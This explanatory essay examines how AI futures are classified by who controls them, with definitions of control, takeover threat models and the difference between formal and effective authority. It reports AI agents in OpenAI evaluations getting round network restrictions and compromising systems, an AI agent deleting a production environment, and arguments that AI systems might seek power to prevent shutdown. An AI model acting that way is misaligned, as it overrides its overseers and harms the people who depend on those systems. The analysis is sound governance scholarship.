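# What it means for an agent or group to control the long-run future

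## Why AI futures are sorted by who is in control

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) often describe possible futures by who ends up in charge: AI systems, some group of people, or nobody. The practice comes from AI safety and AI governance, the fields concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI, and it draws on older political philosophy about what it means to hold power. The worry that machines could take control predates computers. Samuel Butler explored the idea of machines overtaking their makers in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), though the machines never take control in it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, recounts that Alan Turing cited the novel the one time he wrote about such a loss of control.

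Most risk assessments instead sort dangers by cause. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. Misalignment means that an AI system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended. In an accident, neither a person nor an AI intends the harm, as when a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose and a patient takes it. Harm from structural pressure is harder to blame on anyone because it comes from the situation. For example, competing companies may each cut their safety work to keep up with the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, groups risks in roughly this way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

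Sorting AI futures by cause helps people who want to prevent a harm, but the cause doesn't determine the outcome. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) raised the possibility that a person could tell a capable AI system to resist all interference and ignore later requests. This deliberate human act would produce a system that no one could recall. Competition, likewise, might end with one winner in control, with every competitor handing its decisions to machines, or with a struggle that no one controls.

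Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts bad outcomes partly by cause and partly by who ends up in control in his essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Two of his five families, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment, are causes. Two more, a concentration of power among a few people and a worldwide shift towards authoritarian states, describe who ends up in control. The last is a "hot mess" with no single cause, which he guesses is how a transition to advanced AI would go badly if it did. Barak does not claim that the families are mutually exclusive. He wants to compare remedies, and who ends up in control matters for that comparison because restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties makes misuse harder but also concentrates power.

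### The three branches

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) lists three ways AI might disempower humanity. A group of humans might use AI to seize power, disempowering everyone else. AI systems might spread into so many parts of life that the world becomes too complex for humans to understand or meaningfully shape. Or AI systems might seize power themselves, which Bales calls AI takeover. He credits the first scenario to Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) and draws his notion of takeover, which is the focus of the rest of the paper, from Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

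Bales offers these three routes as examples, and his argument doesn't require the list to be complete or the routes to be mutually exclusive. A classification by control sorts futures by who ends up holding it. The three routes end with some humans in control, nobody in control, or AI systems in control. Bales was listing ways for humanity at large to lose control, which is the only reason the list has no outcome where it keeps control.

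The easiest case to leave out is the one in which nobody is in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, leaves it out of *Stages of Survival*. His scheme has five outcomes, based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or beats humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. In one, the world permanently does without AGI. In the other four, either humans keep control of AGI or the AGIs take control, with or without a catastrophe. Mowshowitz acknowledges that people disagree about how to classify many scenarios, both over who caused the catastrophe and over whether there was one. A world that nobody controls would have to be classed under humans or AGIs, although neither controls it.

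There is a good argument for giving a separate branch to a world that neither humans nor AI control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. Bengio's first edition describes a related idea, "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for real oversight, or stop checking because they trust the results. No system has to act against them. Some of these cases may turn out to be AI control after all, if the trusted systems are making the choices.

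Classifying a future by who is in control does not settle whether it is good. Barak holds that life under AI, or under a small unelected group, would be bad even if people were materially well off. Bales leaves open that some human disempowerment might be desirable, and notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from a democracy losing it.

### "Anyone's" control and human control

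The best-known official definition of loss of control covers only part of this scheme. The first edition of Bengio's International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, applied the term to scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do a wide variety of tasks) come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The February 2026 edition kept "anyone's" but required that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". Its glossary still has the older ending.

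Others have changed the first half to refer to humans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has almost the same sentence as the 2025 edition, except that the systems operate "outside of human control". The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Chin and colleagues, summarising the 2026 edition, write "human control" where Bengio and colleagues wrote "anyone's".

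These writers probably all mean much the same thing, since Bengio and colleagues themselves go on to discuss systems that undermine human control. Read strictly, though, "outside human control" and "outside anyone's control" differ when one AI system controls another. Suppose system A takes all its orders from system B, and no person can direct either. A is outside human control, but whether it is outside anyone's control depends on whether B counts as someone. If AI systems count, "outside anyone's control" covers only systems that answer to nobody, which excludes most of the systems in a well-organised AI takeover. If only people count, the phrase means the same as "outside human control" and doesn't separate the AI branch from the branch in which nobody is in charge.

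Neither wording covers the human branch. A clique that seizes a country with the help of obedient AI systems has those systems under control. The UN panel's word "humans" is looser. It might mean that no human can stop the system or that humans in general cannot, and only the second is true under such a clique.

### Terms

Control is roughly the ability to choose among several attainable outcomes and reliably bring about the chosen one. Influence is any effect on an outcome, including effects too weak or erratic to count as control. A controller is any agent or group that has control over a given matter.

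An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that selects actions because they promote some goal. In the narrower technical sense, an "AI agent" is a system that plans, uses tools and carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of them, that the agent acts to bring about. Some philosophers object that nothing has goals unless it can care about something ("give a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase), and that caring requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales grants the objection some weight, but replies that being goal-driven in a less demanding sense is arguably enough to raise the worry about power.

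Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system can therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still be misaligned with everybody else. Misalignment also does not require malice. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

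Power comes in two kinds. Power-over, an idea that Bales takes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. Having power over people need not disempower them. The philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides the training and positions with the team's consent and for its good. Gaining power-to need not harm others either. A researcher who grows rich by curing cancer also benefits the patients.

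Because of this difference, it doesn't follow that humans will lose out just because AI systems seek power. Many researchers expect goal-driven AI systems to seek power because money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, but this is a prediction about power-to. It would directly imply that humans lose out only if it were about illegitimate power over them, since someone is always subject to that kind of power. Bales concludes that the argument from powerful AI to powerless humans needs further premises, for instance that the systems take resources humans depend on, or that force serves the systems' goals better than trade.

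The "long-run future" is the broad course of civilisation over centuries and beyond: who exists, what the world's resources are used for, and which institutions and values persist. It does not include most day-to-day decisions, so people could lead pleasant lives with no say in where civilisation is going. Bales counts the loss of that say as one of three forms of disempowerment. Not every powerful agent would want to control the long-run future. A trading system whose goal is to advise on one stock within the next minute has little reason to influence the next thousand years, but one built to make as much money as possible, without limit of time or method, might have a strong reason to.

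### Six test cases

Six imaginary futures put pressure on these ideas. Each is a simplification, and each contains a feature that pulls against an easy label.

Case 1 is an elected president who asks an AI system what to do about every matter of state and signs whatever it recommends. She has the legal right to refuse but has never used it.

In the second case, a dictator rules through AI systems that run the police, the army and the economy. The systems obey him completely and have no aims of their own, and no other human has any say.

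In the third case, rival firms and states hand more and more decisions to AI because any that hold back fall behind. No one controls this competition, and it leads to a future that almost none of the participants would have chosen.

In Case 4, AI systems govern from day to day under a written charter, making policy and spending public money. Citizens can amend the charter by vote, and the systems then follow the new text.

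Case 5: A ruler has engineers upload him by reproducing his mind as a computer program. He runs many copies of the program and gives them the chief offices of state. The copies start out identical but then have different experiences.

In Case 6, humans and AI systems govern the world together, and no major decision takes effect unless both agree.

### Over what, by whom and for how long

Who is in control depends on what is being controlled. The official definitions concern control of an AI system, which Bengio's first edition describes as the ability to oversee it and to adjust or halt it when it misbehaves. Bales is concerned with control of the decisions that shape civilisation. People can lose one kind of control without losing the other. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the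 company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. People had lost control of those agents for a time, but that does not mean the agents had gained control of the long-run future. Conversely, every owner might be able to switch off their own AI systems while no owner or group of owners could change the overall direction of civilisation. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on the subject often assume that losing control of AI systems leads to losing control of everything else, without explaining how.

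Sorting futures this way also requires care about who counts as being in control. Chin and colleagues treat control as relative, so one group may have it while another has lost it in the same situation. The claim that "humans are in control" can therefore be true of five people but false of the other eight billion. They also allow the party that sets goals to be a single mind, a hierarchy or a looser collective, which raises the question of when many people or programs count as one controller. The sorting must also allow for futures in which no one is in control.

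The official wordings have changed most on how long a loss of control lasts. An unclear path back might still exist, and an extremely costly one does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible, and treats the impossible cases as locked in indefinitely, though not always as fatal. Bales describes how even a real takeover might end. AI systems would have most reason to dominate humans while they were strong enough to do so but still needed human labour or feared human resistance. Once neither was true, they might leave people alone. He also mentions a stranger possibility, in which humans make a plan and die out, leaving AI systems to carry it out. He suggests that humanity would, in a sense, still be directing civilisation, though no human would be alive to change the plan.

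## Choosing a definition of control

Whether anyone controls the future in the six cases depends partly on what "control" means. Political theorists and AI researchers have used at least four meanings: the ability to make others act, the ability to achieve things, a capacity to interfere that may go unused, and the ability to set goals and reach them. Applying them to the same future can lead to different conclusions. A sorting scheme needs a meaning that works equally well for a dictator, a committee, an AI system and a world with nobody in charge.

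### Making others act

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl defines A's power over B as the difference between the probability that B acts in a certain way when A intervenes and the probability that B acts that way when A doesn't. If the two are equal, A has no power over B in that respect. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. He has no power over the drivers, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have power over them when he orders traffic to turn at a junction where it usually goes straight ahead.

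Control needs a similar comparison, because otherwise someone who is good at predicting events can seem to cause them. Dahl ran into this problem when he and two colleagues used roll-call votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 US senators by influence. A senator with no position of his own who always guessed which way the majority would go and voted with it would have ranked at the top. Dahl calls such a senator a chameleon and points out that the Senate has power over him. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) discusses a related view, that people who get what they want without trying are lucky rather than powerful.

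Power-over is still a poor definition of control, because agents can have a great deal of power over one another in a world that nobody controls. In Case 3, each firm or state that hands more decisions to AI pushes its rivals to do the same when they otherwise would not have. By Dahl's test, every competitor has power over the others, but none of them can choose where the race leads.

Dahl's measure also leaves out what A wants. He describes a father who asks his son to stay at home on Saturday and mow the lawn. The son would otherwise have stayed at home, but the request always sends him off swimming. The father changes what his son does but never gets the lawn mowed. Dahl treats this as negative power, though he admits that people don't ordinarily call it power. Max Weber's older definition, which appears beside Dahl's in Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, is closer to control here.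 Weber defines power as the chance of realising one's own will even against the resistance of others.

Finally, Dahl deliberately restricts power to relations among people. Extending his definition to AI systems is fairly easy, but a controller of the long-run future might have no one to exercise power over. If humanity died out and AI systems settled the galaxy, they could decide what happened to the galaxy without making any person do anything.

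### Being able to achieve things

Power-to applies even in an empty galaxy, because it concerns what an agent can do rather than whom it can command. But it measures an agent's general means, whereas control is over some particular matter. The competitors in Case 3 might all grow richer and more capable every year without any of them becoming able to steer the outcome.

Failing to distinguish the two kinds of power also leads to the bad argument that because AI systems will gain power, humans must lose it. The argument assumes that power has a "dual nature", so that one party's gain is always another's loss. Bales accepts this for illegitimate power-over, but the power that AI systems have reason to seek is power-to, so the argument uses "power" in two senses.

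One way to repair the argument is to show that AI systems would gain power over humans in particular. They might seek this power to get human labour, or to stop people from shutting them down or building a competitor. But a system could pay for labour, and using force would be risky. Humans would probably retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and if several powers were competing, humans might ally with some systems against others.

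The other repair is to show that humans would lose out as a side effect of AI systems gaining or using power-to. When one party acquires scarce resources, less is left for everyone else, and anyone who reshapes the physical world changes it for everybody living there. This version doesn't require AI systems to have the goal of ruling people, and it would apply even to systems so capable that humans were neither useful nor dangerous to them. How much humans lost would depend on how many resources the systems' goals required. A system with modest goals would need few, although Bales notes that enough modest systems could together strip an area bare, like locusts.

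Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. *Domination* means being subject to someone's illegitimate power. *Incapacitation* means losing the power to do what a good life requires, such as getting food and shelter or forming friendships. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Any one of these can happen without the others. If AI systems took most of the farmland, people could be incapacitated without being given any orders. Bales's own example of disenfranchisement is a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well on them, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galactic civilisation. The systems might leave the Earth alone out of concern for humans, or because humans had weapons that made seizing it too dangerous. Either way, humans would run their own affairs but have no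 say in the broadest course of events. Bales acknowledges that some people would not call this disempowerment.

Disenfranchisement is the form closest to losing control of the long-run future, but Bales defines it by influence, which is weaker than control. Humans could lose the ability to steer civilisation while still affecting it in many ways, and so lose control without being fully disenfranchised. He also defines it for humans as a species, so even the whims of a single human dictator would count as human influence. Humanity is therefore not disenfranchised in Case 2, although almost everyone alive has no say. This definition is useful for distinguishing human rule from AI rule, but it doesn't distinguish the dictatorship from a democracy.

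### Power that nobody uses

Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit the view that domination requires only the ability to control someone, whether or not anyone exercises it. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still under the master's power. Bales thinks that AI systems would plausibly dominate humans in this sense if they became capable enough and ran the crucial military and economic systems, even if they never interfered. He mentions a possible exception if the AI systems set up institutions that limit their own members' power over humans. He finds this fairly clear, so he sets potential domination aside and concentrates on active domination.

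Pettit is right that an ability can exist without being used. The president in Case 1 has never refused a recommendation, but that alone does not show that she couldn't. The citizens in Case 4 might still be in control even if they left their charter unamended for 50 years, provided that an amendment would work when they tried it.

However, an unused capacity to interfere is not enough for control, because interfering is much easier than steering. Several nuclear-armed states might each be able to wreck civilisation, but that ability would not let any of them choose the future it wanted. If the capacity to interfere were control, they would all control the same future at once.

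Domination also depends on legitimacy, and people disagree about what makes power legitimate. Bales finds two views in Amy Allen's work. On the first, which he prefers, power over people is domination unless the holder exercises it *for* their benefit. On the second, it isn't domination if they in fact benefit. An AI system that paid good wages purely for its own ends would dominate its workers on the first view but might not on the second. If control meant domination, observers would have to settle this dispute before working out who was running the government in Case 4. It is better to find out who is in control first and argue about legitimacy afterwards.

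### Setting goals and reaching them

Chin and colleagues define control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. They shorten this to being able to "set and get" goals. They chose a broad definition because engineering definitions suit a nuclear power plant but not a schoolteacher or a political party, which can be in control without machinery.

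Each condition rules out some outcomes. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because it isn't attainable. Winning the lottery without cheating is possible, but nobody can do it reliably. The sun rises reliably, but it will do so whatever anyone does, so humanity does not control the sunrise.

Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. The two can overlap. The United States set itself the goal of putting a man on the moon, and its government was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers at the programme's height. A simple thermostat is only a system, because someone else decides how warm the room should be. The AIs in Case 2 are also only a system, because the dictator sets the goals, even though the AIs do nearly all the work of ruling and might look like the most powerful things in the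 country by the standard of power-to. AI systems can also be entities if their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Chin and colleagues don't require consciousness for this, just as a company can aim at profit without being conscious.

On one account, control has four requirements, starting with the ability to set goals and change them. A government that can't get enough votes to pass any bill still exists, but it can't set goals through legislation. The ability to change goals matters too. For example, a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can save most of the holiday by booking a later flight, but may lose all of it by insisting on the original route and flight.

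The second requirement is a working control loop, in which the system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and then senses what has changed. A truck driver can lose control at any of these steps. The sun may blind him, he may see an obstacle but be too tired to react, or his brakes may fail.

The next requirement is *requisite variety*, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby. The system must have enough capacity to cope with the disturbances its environment produces. A heating system that copes with a normal winter may be too weak for a blizzard, and one that measures the temperature only once a year would fail however powerful it was. The capacity must also be available in practice. If the owner has capped the heater's output to save fuel, the room may go cold even though the heater could have kept it warm.

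The fourth requirement, goal alignment, applies when parts of a system have goals of their own. A delivery company doesn't steer each truck itself, so its drivers' goals have to fit the company's wherever the two interact. The company needn't care if a driver wants to learn the guitar in his spare time, but it matters a lot if he drives off and steals the goods. He still controls the truck then, but the company has lost control of the delivery. Misalignment can also come from a badly chosen target. If the company pays a bonus for parcels scanned at the right address, a dishonest driver can scan them there and keep them.

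The last two requirements often conflict. Drivers who must follow instructions exactly are less likely to pursue their own aims, but also less able to deal with a closed road. The dictator in Case 2 would face the same problem. His AIs need enough freedom to handle events he hasn't foreseen, and the more freedom they have, the more his control depends on their sharing his goals.

A weakness in the definition shows up when Chin and colleagues formalize it. They describe a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that returns "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of a particular goal *g* if it has a system available for which the answer is yes. It is in control in general if it only sets goals, and uses systems, for which the answer is yes.

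The general version is too easy to satisfy. A prisoner who has learned to want only what the warden allows, such as reading and exercise, would count as in control, because his goals are plausible and take some effort, and he reliably achieves them, while a fellow prisoner who keeps trying to escape and failing would not. By the same reasoning, an AI government could put its human subjects in control by persuading them to want less.

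### Losing control of AI and losing control of the future

Chin and colleagues ask whether people can still secure the things they care about, such as a reliable supply of food, whereas the official definitions of loss of control concern AI systems. Controlling AI systems may help people secure those things, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

People can lose control of an AI system without losing much else, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 and a failure at Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing provider, both show. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote one of the company's environments, causing a regional outage of more than 13 hours. The damage was serious, but temporary and limited to one part of the business. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems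 at all. Similarly, a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and shapes their behaviour with rules and bonuses. It is far less clear that this would work with AI systems much more capable than the people meant to manage them, because a company can dismiss a driver, but people might be unable to remove such a system.

Owners can also lose control of what matters to them while their AI systems stay obedient, as might happen in Case 3. A small commercial example is Klarna, a financial technology company, which announced in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, found that it had gone too far and began hiring again. The trouble came from Klarna weakening its own ability to deal with customers' harder problems, not from an assistant resisting its owner.

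People can lose control without anyone else gaining it. Fake evidence is now easy to generate and hard to check. If enough of it reached the courts, judges could lose the ability to establish what had happened, without any AI system gaining the ability to decide cases. Many organisations could also lose control at the same moment. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault at one of them could disable many companies.

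### Can anyone control a society?

Some theorists think the whole discussion rests on a mistake about societies. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account of social systems. On their view, a political system is more like a turbulent ecology than a machine. It continually reproduces itself according to its own internal logic, so outsiders can only "perturb" it, not command it. They recommend "attunement", which means observing how the system works and intervening in ways it can absorb. Kimmel (2023), in *Inviting systemic self-organization*, similarly argues that people who regulate complex systems well exploit or "ride on" their dynamics rather than working against them to "control" them.

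Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. A delivery company observes its drivers, sets constraints and incentives, and adjusts these when the results are poor, but it doesn't move the drivers' hands. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. Chin and colleagues accept that no entity ever has absolute control, because no goal is certain, no control loop is perfect and no system can cope with everything. But if we drop the word "control", we can no longer distinguish a government that can steer its economy towards its aims from one that can't.

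This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that control must consist of giving commands, but it is weaker if the results of perturbing a society are unpredictable. In that case, even a ruler who perturbs it skilfully will not reliably get the chosen result, and so isn't in control by Chin and colleagues' own definition. How predictable societies are is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the timescale. A central bank may be able to steer inflation over a few years, but it is much harder to believe that anyone living in 1700 could have steered the world to a chosen state in 2000. The objection therefore doesn't make control impossible to define, but it suggests that control of the long-run future may have been rare or absent so far.

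### A definition for sorting futures

For sorting futures, the best definition of control is an agent's or group's ability to choose among several attainable outcomes and reliably bring about the chosen one. Like Chin and colleagues' definition, it combines choosing and achieving, but it depends on which outcomes are open to the controller, whatever the controller wants. The contented prisoner controls whether he reads this afternoon, because he could read or not, but he doesn't control whether he leaves, even though he doesn't mind staying.

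Requiring that an agent could get any of several outcomes also builds in Dahl's comparison. Suppose an agent can choose either of two incompatible outcomes and gets its choice 90% of the time. The first outcome then happens 90% of the time when the agent chooses it and at most 10% of the time when the agent chooses the second, so the choice changes the first outcome's probability by at least 80 percentage points. In general, if the agent succeeds with probability *r*, the change is at least 2*r* − 1. The man on the street corner fails this test because he couldn't have made the drivers keep left. The chameleon senator also fails, because he couldn't have made the vote go the other way. Foregone conclusions don't require a separate rule, since nobody can choose whether the sun rises.

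A definition of control that compares two choices, rather than action with inaction, allows a controller to do nothing. For example, someone who leaves the heating at 20 degrees because she likes it there controls the temperature if she could have set it to 15. Chin and colleagues call control an active state, but they also accept that a control loop can include a decision not to act.

Under this definition, control is only partly zero-sum. Two rivals can't both reliably get their way on the same matter, because when they choose incompatible outcomes, at least one must fail. If AI systems could bring about whichever future they chose against all human opposition, humans opposed to them would not be in control. But humans could lose control without any AI system gaining it.

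Some terms remain vague. Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "reliably" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. An engineer might require equipment to work 95% of the time, and a traveller might expect to arrive barring extraordinary circumstances. This suits engineers and travellers but not comparisons between rulers, because a ruler with low standards would be in control while a more demanding one in the same position would not. The standard has to be set independently of the ruler, and there is no obvious number to choose. It also has to specify what the controller must be able to withstand. Weber's phrase about resistance helps, since a ruler who gets his way only when nobody objects has little control. But a dictator might be secure against protests and helpless against a plague, and which threats should count is a matter of judgement.

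"Attainable" is even harder to define, because it changes with time and circumstances. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but feasible by the mid-twentieth century. In politics and economics, as Chin and colleagues note, what someone can attain also depends on who they are and what resources they have. For the long-run future, it makes a large difference whether one counts only outcomes a government could bring about with its present means or also those it could reach with technology it has yet to develop. The outcomes must also differ in ways that matter. A ruler who could fix only the design of the flag for a thousand years would not control the future in any interesting sense.

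Much can depend on the word "attainable", as in Case 1. Refusal looks attainable because the president has a legal right to refuse. But if her ministries can no longer draw up a budget or run a hospital without the AI, refusing might bring the government to a halt, and it is doubtful that she would then have a second outcome to choose.

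## Telling formal authority from effective control

The president in Case 1 has legal authority, but whether she has control depends on what would happen if she refused. Lawyers call the recognised right to decide *de jure* power, or formal authority. They call the ability to decide what happens in practice *de facto* power, or effective control. The same party usually has both. The cases where different parties hold them matter most for classifying AI futures, because control could pass to AI systems while every office, law and required signature stayed in place.

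### Why the holder of a right gives way

Someone with formal authority can lose effective control even if nobody disobeys an order. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens between a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as the manager who works for it.

The agent looks for a project on the principal's behalf among several candidates that look identical at first. The principal's best project would earn her *B*, and the agent's best project would give him a private benefit *b*. If the agent's best project goes ahead, the principal gets α*B* on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide. Both know that at least one candidate is bad enough that choosing blindly isn't worth the risk.

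1. A contract gives one party the right to choose the project.
2. Both parties investigate. The principal learns what every project would yield with probability *E*, and the agent does with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing.
3. The party without the right to choose reports as much of what it has learned as it likes.
4. The party with the right picks a project, or none.

Suppose the principal has the right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent thinks. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal, because it is worth α*B to her on average and doing nothing is worth zero. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and say the agent then has real authority, their term for effective control over the decision. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

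Suppose the principal is informed 20% of the time (*E*) and the agent 90% of the time (*e*). She makes the choice in 20% of cases. He makes it in 72% (90% of the 80% in which she is uninformed), although she could overrule him every time. In the remaining 8% there is no project. Her right to decide matters only when both are informed and want different things, so for given levels of effort it is worth *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*, where α is the probability that they want the same project and *B* is her gain from the project she prefers. If α is 0.6, that is about 7% of *B*.

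Aghion and Tirole also explain why a principal might give away the right to decide. An agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so close supervision reduces his initiative. This part of the model may not apply to an AI adviser, whose effort need not fall when its advice goes unused.

The rest fits Case 1 closely. The president is rarely informed and the AI nearly always is, so the AI has real authority over almost everything she signs. Her perfect record of approval suggests that either their aims coincide almost perfectly or she isn't judging for herself, though we can't tell which from the signatures alone. If she judged 100 matters for herself, with a 90% chance on each that she and the AI would favour the same option, the chance of her agreeing every time would be 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 38,000.

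Even an ignorant principal has some leverage if she can check evidence. In a variant of the model, one of the plausible projects would lose her money, and she can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves his proposal isn't that one. A president who couldn't draft a budget might still demand proof that the AI's budget won't bankrupt the state. But she has to be able to follow the proof, and she could lose that ability after years of relying on an adviser.

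### Control inside someone else's limits

Overruling someone after the fact is often difficult, a case Aghion and Tirole also consider. Suppose an agent can start a project without permission, and the principal can reverse it, but the trouble of doing so is worse than a small mistake and not as bad as a large one. She will reverse only the large mistakes, so the agent can do anything that would harm her less than the trouble of stopping it. Aghion and Tirole's examples are a country that can take authority back from its president only by impeachment, and managers who lose control of a company only through a takeover or a fight over shareholders' votes.

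This is a kind of nested control, in which one party controls a matter inside limits that another party sets. For example, a landlord might lock a flat's thermostat so that it works only between 17 and 22 degrees. The tenant then controls the temperature within that range, and the landlord controls the range. They can both be in control because these are different matters, but the landlord could end the tenant's control by narrowing the range to a single setting, and the tenant has no way to do the same to the landlord.

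Some AI companies split authority over model releases. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. A committee within the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But this power does little to limit the chief executive's control unless the committee learns enough about each model to know when to use it.

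Control of the long-run future depends on how much of what matters falls inside the limits. If the charter in Case 4 only banned human extinction and citizens could never change it, they would have a valuable safeguard, but the AIs would choose almost everything else. Because the citizens can amend the charter, they can take control of any policy they care about, provided the amendment process works.

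### Chains of ownership

An investor can control a company through a chain of other companies while receiving only a small share of its profits. Suppose she owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of company B, which owns 51% of company C. If every share carries one vote and a simple majority decides, she chooses A's board, A's board votes its shares to choose B's, and B's board chooses C's, so she can decide who runs C. But if each company pays out all its profits, she receives only 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13%, of C's profits. The other 87% goes to the minority shareholders of the three companies, whom she can outvote. Adding a fourth company, also 51% owned, would bring her share below 7%.

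Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, traced such chains across the world economy. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database and followed their shareholders and subsidiaries outwards to build a network of about 600,000 owners and firms joined by a million ownership links. They then calculated how much of the corporations' revenue each owner controlled, directly or through other firms. In their main version, an owner with more than half of a firm's shares controls all of it.

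The ownership network is shaped like a bow tie, with a small core of firms that own shares in one another in the middle, their outside owners on one side, and the firms they own on the other. In total, 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the corporations' revenue. Within the core, 147 firms held nearly 40% of that control and had almost complete control over themselves. Vitali and colleagues call the core, which consists mostly of financial institutions, an economic "super-entity".

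These figures measure votes that owners could cast, so they are closer to formal authority than to effective control. A fund manager with shares in thousands of companies can't study every decision and, by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, will usually approve what the executives propose. The 147 firms also compete with one another, and their combined votes don't show that they could agree on anything.

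### Decisive influence

Merger regulators need a definition of control that they can apply before anyone fights over a company. The European Union's 2004 merger regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business, through rights, contracts or any other means. Under the European Commission's guidance, a firm can have control without having used it. The Commission also considers turnout at shareholder meetings, not just the formal share of votes. If a shareholder has 40% of the votes and only 70% of votes are usually cast, that shareholder has 57% of the votes cast and normally wins, so the Commission can treat it as the controller. Long supply contracts or loans can also contribute to control when they come with a stake in the company or similar ties.

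When deciding which mergers companies must report, the United States defines control of a corporation as owning at least half of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. That rule is much easier to apply, but it would not cover the shareholder who has effective control with 40%.

European law also treats the power to block strategic decisions as a form of control. Two parent companies that each own half of a joint venture have joint control, because neither can set the venture's budget or choose its senior managers without the other. A single shareholder that can veto these decisions but can't impose its own has what the Commission calls negative control. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over winding up the company, don't count as control.

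Regulators have good reason to include blockers in their definition of control, since a veto over a rival's business plan is enough to weaken competition. But that definition is too broad for sorting futures, because an agent can interfere without being able to steer. The humans and AIs in Case 6 have vetoes of this kind over each other.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has divided these powers unusually explicitly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public offering, describes two special shares with no claim on profits. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, and lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the board. The other belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders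 generally. Anthropic completed the offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026).

Neither the founders' 50.1% of the general vote nor the trust's board majority is enough to establish control of the company. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as though they were shares of one vote. It also notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of the co-founders, run the company as chief executive and president. So the trust chooses most of the board, the founders control general shareholder votes, and executives make most decisions within whatever limits the board sets.

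Public shareholders have the other 49.9% of the general vote but almost no power while the founders vote together. Indices of voting power are designed to measure this kind of mismatch between votes and power. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that two business partners, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but in shares without a vote on general matters. Anthropic's suppliers have some contractual rights, such as over when it can draw on promised financing, but Zinner points out that this doesn't show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on the company.

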